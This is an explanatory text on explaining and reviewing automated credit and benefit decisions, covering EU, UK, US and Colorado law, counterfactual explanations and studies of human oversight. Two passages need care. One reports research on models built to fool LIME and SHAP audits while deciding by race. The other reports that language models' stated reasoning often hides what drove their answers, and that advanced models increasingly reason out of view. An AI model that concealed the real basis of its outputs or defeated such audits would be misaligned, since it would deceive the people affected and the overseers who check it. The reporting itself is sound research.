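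Logs also let managers monitor staff. An investigator needs to know that officer 217 took 40 seconds, but a manager could use the same log to rank officers by speed or pressure those who often overrule the model. Officers who know this may leave applications open longer without reading them more carefully, which would make the log less reliable. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers who will be subject to a high-risk system, but it is unclear whether this covers an officer who uses the system to assess other people.

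Ojewale and colleagues warn that keeping logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and they want access to the logs to be auditable too. Solozobov's schema identifies staff by pseudonym by default. Shi and DiFranzo recommend deriving separate views from one record, so that each audience gets only what it needs. The applicant could see her data, its source and the rule the bank applied. The vendor could receive the forty items and the score without her name, and only an investigator would see who the officer was and how long the review took.

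## Explaining a decision to the person affected

With a complete log, the bank could work out why it refused the roof loan, but the applicant needs a reason she can understand and, if it is wrong, dispute. EU data protection law gives people a right to such an explanation in some cases. The leading ruling on what they must receive is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

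### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The GDPR entitles people to this information when a decision about them is solely automated.

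The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to tell her no more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The ruling was final, and the City of Vienna had to enforce it. CK received nothing new after the ruling, but the city decided that the company had done enough.

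CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. It should also disclose the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court wanted a check because the score that the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

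The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2022. On 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won, the Court of Justice ruled that she is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible so that she can comment on the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, however complicated the calculation. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company had produced two conflicting assessments of her, it would also have to explain the difference.

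A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the judges left CK's own dispute to the Vienna court.

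The applicant's bank would struggle to comply with this ruling. It cannot give a court the model's weights because the vendor has never shared them. It would need the vendor's help even to find out what her score would have been without the unpaid telephone bill. The bank might argue instead that the ruling does not apply because a loan officer confirmed the refusal. However, under the Court's SCHUFA judgment, a score can itself count as an automated decision.

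### Other duties to give reasons

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human confirms. It applies when a deployer relies on the output of a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An affected person who believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

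Mahale points out that neither of these covers how the system produced its output. On that reading, the bank could tell the applicant that the model scored her at 583, that the bank requires 600 and that an officer confirmed the refusal. It would not have to mention the telephone bill. A court might interpret "main elements" more broadly, since the officer had little information besides the score. The vendor, which knows the most about the model, owes her no explanation under this article.

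Mahale treats the right as already in force. A bank could object that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it does not yet have a high-risk system.

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, and a list of more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against her.

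Another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would probably have helped this applicant more. When a lender refuses credit because of information from a credit bureau, the Act requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute errors in it. She could have found the telephone bill in her file without learning anything about the model.

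On 1 January 2027, a new Colorado act will extend the duty to give reasons beyond credit to education, jobs, housing, insurance, health care and public benefits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the system's role. The person can ask for false data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, so they depend on the state's attorney general to enforce it.

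The attorney general also writes the detailed rules. The August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require deployers to give specific principal reasons, as federal credit law does. If a score was among the reasons, the deployer would have to disclose it and the data behind it. In one example, software uses a tenant's rental history and credit score to rate her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, and the landlord doubles her deposit as a result. The notice has to include all of this. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach, which would be a problem for a bank that cannot examine its own model. The draft would let deployers withhold trade secrets if they told the person they were doing so, but unlike the GDPR, it would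 not provide for automatic independent review of the secret.

Colorado's attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The rules presume that a score influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed the score before or while deciding, so a bank could not avoid the notice just by having an officer confirm each refusal. Lenders may be able to send one letter instead of two, because the 6 May version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) accepted the federal credit notice if it also met the state's requirements.

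California's rules start on the same day but work differently. People there can ask how a system processed their information, including its parameters and the specific output (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules cover only systems that make decisions without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who analyses the output, can interpret it and has the authority to change the decision.

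### Two correct explanations of one refusal

Regulation B asks for the principal reasons, while the Court of Justice suggested telling people what would have changed the result. These can point to different factors. Suppose the bank replaced the vendor's model with a short formula:

S = 535 + 3I + 4J − 2D − 20B

S is the score, I is monthly income in hundreds of euros, J is years in the current job, D is debt in thousands of euros, and B is the number of unpaid bills in the credit bureau's file. The applicant earns €2,400 a month, has been in her job for two years, owes €6,000 and has one bill listed as unpaid. Her score is 535 + 72 + 8 − 12 − 20 = 583, 17 points short of the cut-off.

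To measure what each factor contributed, the bank has to compare her with someone. It chooses the average applicant, who scores 647. Each factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average.

| Factor | Applicant | Average | Contribution | Change that would reach 600 on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,600 | 3 × (24 − 26) = −6 | About €567 more |
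| Years in current job | 2 | 11 | 4 × (2 − 11) = −36 | 4.25 more |
| Existing debt | €6,000 | €4,000 | −2 × (6 − 4) = −4 | None, since repaying everything adds only 12 points |
| Unpaid bills | 1 | 0.1 | −20 × (1 − 0.1) = −18 | Removing the bill |

The contributions add up to −64, the gap between 647 and 583. More than half of that gap comes from her short time in her job. If the bank's letter put the largest factor first, she might conclude that she has to wait several years before applying again.

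The other explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, starts from the cut-off and tells people the smallest change to their data that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations give people this kind of explanation. Removing the unpaid bill would add 20 points and raise the applicant's score to 603. An extra €100 of income, an extra year in her job or €1,000 less debt would add at most four points. In the formula's units, removing one bill is therefore the smallest change that would reverse the refusal.

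Both explanations are correct. Her time in the job accounts for most of the difference between her and the average applicant, but she could get the loan tomorrow if the bureau corrected the entry about the bill. She is the only person who knows the entry is false, so an explanation that leaves out the bill is of little use to her.

Each explanation also depends on whom the bank chooses to compare her with. The commentary on Regulation B lets lenders compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the minimum. Suppose the people who only just passed had the same income and debt as she does, three years in their jobs and no unpaid bills, which would give them a score of 607. Compared with them, she would lose 4 points for her time in the job and 20 for the unpaid bill, so the bill would be the first reason given.

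Which change is smallest depends on how the bank measures size. It could divide each change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much applicants usually differ. If the standard deviation for income is €800, a raise of €567 is a change of 0.7 standard deviations. Only one applicant in ten has an unpaid bill, so the standard deviation for unpaid bills is 0.3, and removing one bill is a change of 3.3 standard deviations. The raise is smaller by this measure, although writing to the credit bureau to have the bill removed would be much easier than getting a raise.

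Both methods also treat the cut-off as fixed. A letter about her income, job and bills leaves out the bank's decision to raise the cut-off in March, without which she would have passed. The letter also doesn't guarantee that she will pass in future, since a score of 603 would be too low if the bank raised the cut-off again, to 610.

Some businesses fear that explanations will reveal how their models work. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in October, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. This worry is realistic for the short formula, because five applicants with sufficiently different data could calculate its five fixed numbers by sharing their scores. Reconstructing a model with forty items that affect one another would take far more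 applicants. Secrecy also matters less when the factors are sound, because an applicant who raises her score by paying her bills has become a better borrower.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The explanations above are faithful, meaning that they report what drove the output. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set out this distinction for language software in 2020 and warned against using people's approval of an explanation as evidence that it is faithful. "Equal weighting" may have sounded reasonable to CK, but it did not explain why she was refused.

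Anyone who can rerun a model can test an explanation of its output. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the main reason for its decision was that she had been in her job for two years. The vendor changes this to eleven years and nothing else, and the score rises from 583 to 585. The bank's reason was plausible but not faithful to how the model scored her. If the vendor then marks her unpaid bill as settled and the score reaches 603, the bill is a better explanation.

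For opaque models, companies often use software that produces explanations after the fact. One common method, LIME, creates many altered versions of an applicant's data, has the model score each one, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, estimates how far each factor moves the score from an average, across many combinations of factors. For the bank's short formula, SHAP would give the contributions in the table if it treated the four factors as independent.

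Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer could fool LIME and SHAP, which both explain a decision by testing the model on altered versions of the applicant. These altered applicants often look unlike any real person, so the researchers built models that could recognise them. The models decided by race, or by gender in a set of German credit data, when an applicant looked realistic, and switched to a harmless factor when the applicant looked altered. LIME and SHAP often reported that harmless factor as the main reason for the decision.

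Even honest developers can find that explanation methods disagree with one another. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had encountered such disagreements in their everyday work. A lender whose methods disagree could choose whichever explanation looked best.

Neither study measured how often real refusal letters give the wrong reasons. Even so, a complaints board should not accept the output of LIME or SHAP as proof of why a bank refused someone. Rerunning the decision with one realistic change to the applicant's data is harder to manipulate, provided the vendor uses the logged model version and inputs.

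### Written reasoning as evidence

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a ready-made explanation. If the bank asked a chatbot to assess the application, the chatbot might write a page of sensible remarks about income and debt and then recommend refusal.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested the reasoning that language models give for their answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples. In some trials, they rearranged the examples so that the correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and they wrote arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

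Later models trained to reason at length acknowledged what had influenced their answers more often, but still usually didn't. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

All these models are now old. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing down their reasoning is closely correlated with improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

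A bank can still use the chatbot's written reasoning for ideas about what to test. If the reasoning cites the applicant's debt, staff can lower the debt figure and run the application again, several times if the answers vary. They should not copy the reasoning into a refusal letter without testing it this way. Using a language model only to draft the letter is less risky. If the bank gives the model the contributions from the short formula, staff can check each sentence of the letter against the table.

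### Readable models or tested ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should make serious decisions with models that people can read, instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. But an explanation that matches in only 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

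Rudin thinks opaque models, usually preferred for their accuracy, are mostly no more accurate than readable ones when the data comes in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan applications. She points to a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than a hundred items. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO helped run a competition in which teams had to build an opaque model of home loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and found it about as accurate as the best opaque ones they had tried.

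In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and London thinks they were right to, because experience showed that it worked. He asks for rigorous testing of a system in a specific use but does not insist on an explanation of how it works. This fits well with Kroll's view that a deployer can answer for having chosen an adequate tool.

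London's argument is weaker for loans than for medicine. Researchers can compare patients who took aspirin with patients who did not, but a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Testing also measures accuracy across many people, so it can miss an error in one person's file. Rudin's argument is stronger for a roof loan, where a readable model may do about as well. Chest X-rays suit London's argument better, because an image has no columns with obvious meanings, and later scans or laboratory tests can often show whether the software was right.

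Rudin's argument about the wrong 10% works against methods such as LIME, which replace the model with an approximation, but not against counterfactual explanations. To produce a counterfactual, the vendor can change the telephone bill, rerun the opaque model itself and report the exact score.

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that many different changes to a person's details could reverse the same decision, and the organisation chooses which to disclose. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision without mentioning that a different postcode would have changed it too. An outsider could see both if the model were readable.

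Rudin proposes a legal ban on opaque models for certain serious decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule that would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. If the vendor's model prevented two more defaults per 1,000 loans than the short formula, the bank would then have to argue to a complaints board that this gain justified refusals its own staff could not explain.

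## Human review in law and in practice

Lawmakers rely heavily on human review, in which a person who can change the outcome examines a system's output before or after it takes effect. For example, a loan officer might look at a model's recommendation and confirm it before the bank sends a refusal letter. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a technology office that serves London's councils, describes two roles for human review in UK data protection law. The review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and therefore which rules apply. It is also a duty that organisations may have to carry out.

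A bank can stay outside the rules on automated decisions by involving a person only as much as the law demands, but an applicant gets a fair hearing only if someone examines her case properly. Several laws therefore try to define the difference between real involvement and token approval.

### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't specify how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

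The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with part of this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

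The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had calculated the score. The lender could not explain the calculation either, because it did not have the information. The applicant's bank has the same difficulty with its vendor.

The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. The law firm Michalsons reproduces this wording. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an analysis by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, quotes the court's observation that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

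The ruling gives no percentage for "strongly". If officers at the bank confirmed 990 of every 1,000 recommended refusals, the applicant would have good evidence of strong reliance. This would hold even if the recommendations were nearly always right, because the test concerns reliance. The bank could argue more persuasively that SCHUFA passed its scores to other companies, whereas the bank may run the vendor's model on its own computers. To rule for the applicant, a court would then have to extend the ruling to scores that a company produces for itself, or find that the officer's click was not meaningful involvement.

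### Five legal tests

| Law | What counts as real human involvement | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, as read in SCHUFA | The article lists no criteria, but a score is itself a decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it | Whether the restrictions on solely automated decisions apply |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system | Whether a high-risk system meets the Act's design requirements, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
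| UK GDPR, Article 22A, with the regulator's draft guidance | In every case, a trained person with authority to change the decision considers the relevant data before the organisation applies it | Whether the safeguards for solely automated decisions apply |
| California's rules | The reviewer can interpret and use the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Whether the rules on automated decisions apply |
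| Colorado SB 26-189 | A trained person with authority to override considers the primary evidence, has enough information about the system, and does not default to its output | Whether the deployer has properly reviewed an adverse decision after a request |

A signature alone does not satisfy any of these tests, but what a company gains by adding a human reviewer depends on the law. Under the GDPR, the UK GDPR and California's rules, the provisions on automated decisions do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved. Littler's *California's long-awaited final regulations*, a guide from an employment law firm, says employers can use human involvement to take a tool out of California's regulations entirely. Colorado's act applies whenever software materially influences a decision, even if a human makes it, so a Colorado lender has less to gain from a token reviewer.

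The British test comes from the UK GDPR's new Article 22A, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate people's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The responsible minister can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement. A future government could therefore tighten or loosen the test for lending, for example, without a new act.

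The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains the test in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and must meet the criteria each time. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some people would get no review. Designing the system does not count as review either, because designers make their choices long before any particular case arises. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part.

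In the ICO guidance's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager can easily understand attendance records. A loan officer who sees only a score and a short summary has much less to review, so their involvement would probably fail the ICO's test.

The guidance was not yet final when the regulator closed its consultation on 29 May 2026. In its note *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, before a statutory code of practice.

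California's definition requires the reviewer to look at "any other information that is relevant" as well as the output (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Colorado's act is more demanding. It requires reviewers to consider available, relevant primary evidence and to have enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations, the categories of data it uses and the principal factors behind the output (Colorado General Assembly). Vendors can keep their weights and source code secret, but they must give deployers instructions for human review where applicable.

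In the loan case, a receipt for the telephone bill would be primary evidence, while the credit bureau's entry is only a second-hand report of the debt. However, Colorado requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender might argue that a phone call to check a €340 bill is reasonable for a €12,000 loan but not for a €200 overdraft. The right to have false data corrected would cover the bureau's entry but not the score, because the act excludes predictions and scores.

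The EU's rule on human oversight applies mainly to providers. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to identify any measures that deployers should take. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

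Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the Act focuses on providers, it does not adequately address two causes of the bias: the design of a system and the context in which people use it. For example, the vendor can put a warning on the officer's screen but cannot reduce the number of applications the bank expects the officer to handle.

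Taken together, the laws require reviewers to have authority, competence, information and some independence from the system's output. None of the five tests sets a minimum time for review.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep discretion over the outcome, and others required human input to be "meaningful". Green objects to all three approaches, and his argument has four steps:

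1. The policies assume that people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
2. Research suggests that people often cannot. They accept bad recommendations and reject good ones, and explanations do not reliably help.
3. Human oversight therefore fails to provide the protection that the policies promise.
4. The promise nevertheless makes it easier to justify using algorithms that are too flawed to operate alone, and the blame for errors can fall on the staff who were supposed to catch them.

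In step four, he argues that such policies are harmful as well as ineffective. An officer who never catches an error does little damage if the bank would have used the same model anyway. But if the bank's board approves a questionable model because an officer will confirm each refusal, the officer's presence has made things worse. The officer may also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a model they had little control over.

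Green wrote about governments, and much of the research behind step two used experiments with no real loans or benefits at stake. Newer studies have tested professionals on tasks closer to their work.

### Authority and independence

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment on human review with about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, while others used one programmed to be fair.

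The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Those who used the fair system made choices with less gender bias, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In this setting, changing the model improved fairness more than human review did.

In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study also found that reviewers need guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. The officers at the applicant's bank have authority to overrule, but if the bank has never told them what would justify overruling, confirming the recommendation is the safer choice.

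From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the category, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

Even a little extra work can discourage people from disagreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Similarly, an officer at the bank can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a justification to overrule it. The bank could require a short reason for either choice.

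The study also found that people sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than enthusiasts did. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. A bank that selected its most enthusiastic users as reviewers might therefore catch fewer errors.

Recommendations can also lead reviewers to show preferences they otherwise would not. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a simulated system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the system even when they thought its recommendations were poor.

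Asking reviewers for a judgment before showing them the recommendation can protect their independence. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they were more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad.

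### Competence and information

Most of the legal tests require competence or training, but they do not say exactly what a reviewer should learn. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

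The 20 hours of training were not enough to protect the doctors from bad advice. Both groups had advice, so the comparison does not show that the doctors would have done better without AI.

Experience in the underlying work gives reviewers some protection against an AI system's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). When the suggestion was correct, both the inexperienced and the most experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for the inexperienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced.

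Showing people how a model works has helped them review its output less than hoped. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), tested 457 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used a model with a built-in bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Among clinicians who also saw an image highlighting what the model had relied on, which should have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two declines was not statistically significant.

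Information about the case itself seems to help more. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores, and at first nobody noticed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the decisions from that period and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

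These results support Colorado's emphasis on primary evidence. A chart of the model's main factors would show the loan officer that a bill recorded as unpaid lowered the score, but not that the applicant had paid it. The officer would need the applicant's receipt, or at least an instruction to ask for one, to notice the error.

### Time and the number of errors

Reviewers can have authority, training and access to the file, and still not open it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Software had flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

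Suppose that 5% of the model's recommendations are wrong. The loan officer reviews 7.5 applications an hour, or 60 in an eight-hour day, and has to find three errors among 57 correct recommendations. Over 250 working days, the model will make 750 errors in 15,000 applications.

Finding errors is only half of the job, because the officer may also overrule recommendations that were correct. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the officer catches, and f the share of correct recommendations that the officer wrongly overrules, then the share of wrong decisions after review is:

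e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the officer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct recommendations. The officer fixes 225 errors, misses 525 and creates 285 new ones. The bank ends the year with 810 wrong decisions, 60 more than if it had followed the model.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the officer fixes more errors than the officer creates. The table shows how this break-even point changes as the model improves, assuming the officer still catches 30% of the model's errors.

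| Wrong recommendations | Errors in 15,000 applications | Errors caught | Share of correct recommendations the officer can overrule before the total rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 750 | 225 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 150 | 45 | 0.3% |

Assuming a constant 30% is probably generous, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Checking loans is a different task, but an officer who encounters one error every 13 working hours may well stop expecting any.

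The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but a wrongful refusal harms an applicant, while a loan to someone who defaults mainly costs the bank money. If the bank considered one wrongful refusal as bad as three bad loans, it could accept a reviewer who created more errors than they fixed, as long as the fixed errors were mostly wrongful refusals. Managers should decide openly how to weigh the two errors, because an officer who has to guess will probably protect the bank's money.

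The bank could also have the officer spend more time on applicants with an unpaid bill on file. In the short formula used earlier, these were about one applicant in ten, or six of the officer's sixty applications a day. If checking an entry with the applicant took 20 minutes, those six would take two hours, leaving almost seven minutes for each of the other 54. If half of such entries were out of date, as in the earlier example of past borrowers, the checks would uncover about three outdated entries a day, though not all of them would have changed the outcome.

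An experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), supports this kind of allocation. Participants used AI to predict students' performance, and having more time made them less likely to stick to the AI's answer. Reserving extra time for predictions in which the AI had low confidence, and explaining that confidence, improved results when those predictions were wrong. At the bank, a score of 583 is close enough to the cut-off to justify some of that extra time.

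### When review improves decisions

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but modestly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than the better of the human or the AI alone. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either, so the evidence does not support a general conclusion that humans make automated decisions worse.

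This finding suggests that reviewers are more likely to help if they have knowledge the system lacks, or are better at some part of the task. The Allegheny call workers met this condition. They also reduced racial disparities, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), in which Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of the county's decisions. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The workers reduced it to 9 points. They told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and adjusted for factors the algorithm did not take into account.

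The workers clearly did more than repeat the score. But a smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were more accurate, since nobody knows the correct answer in every case.

Having software check a person's judgement can also work. In a German breast screening programme, radiologists could choose to use software that alerted them after they marked a highly suspicious mammogram as normal. The software also labelled some images as normal before the radiologists read them. Nora Eisemann and colleagues studied 463,094 women for *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection* (2025) and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with the software and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed.

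A bank could copy the alert by having an officer assess an application first and asking for a second look only if the model strongly disagreed. The bank would lose much of the time the model saves, which may be why companies usually have the human review come second.

### British employers and Dutch caseworkers

Outside experiments, organisations do not always know that their reviewers have so little influence. The ICO, the British regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Many employers said that their tools only supported human decisions, but according to a summary of the findings on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the tools were often making the decisions with no meaningful human involvement. These employers may therefore owe candidates safeguards that they do not provide.

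Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. Even if the recruiter reads those carefully, no human has considered the other 450, so only the top 50 applicants received human review.

The employers volunteered to talk to the ICO, so the report cannot show how common the problem is across the country. Employers with something to hide had little reason to take part, which makes it more likely that the findings understate it. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

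Human review was part of one of the Netherlands' worst administrative failures. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to assign risk scores to childcare benefit applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Caseworkers reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of why the system had flagged each one.

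A caseworker in this position knows only that something may be wrong. A missing signature or a small unreported change in income can then seem to confirm the suspicion, even if neither had anything to do with the score. The caseworkers also could not object to the use of nationality in a particular case, because they did not know what had contributed to the score, so their review was not an effective check on how the model had produced it.

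The authority often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefits over minor mistakes, which left many families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

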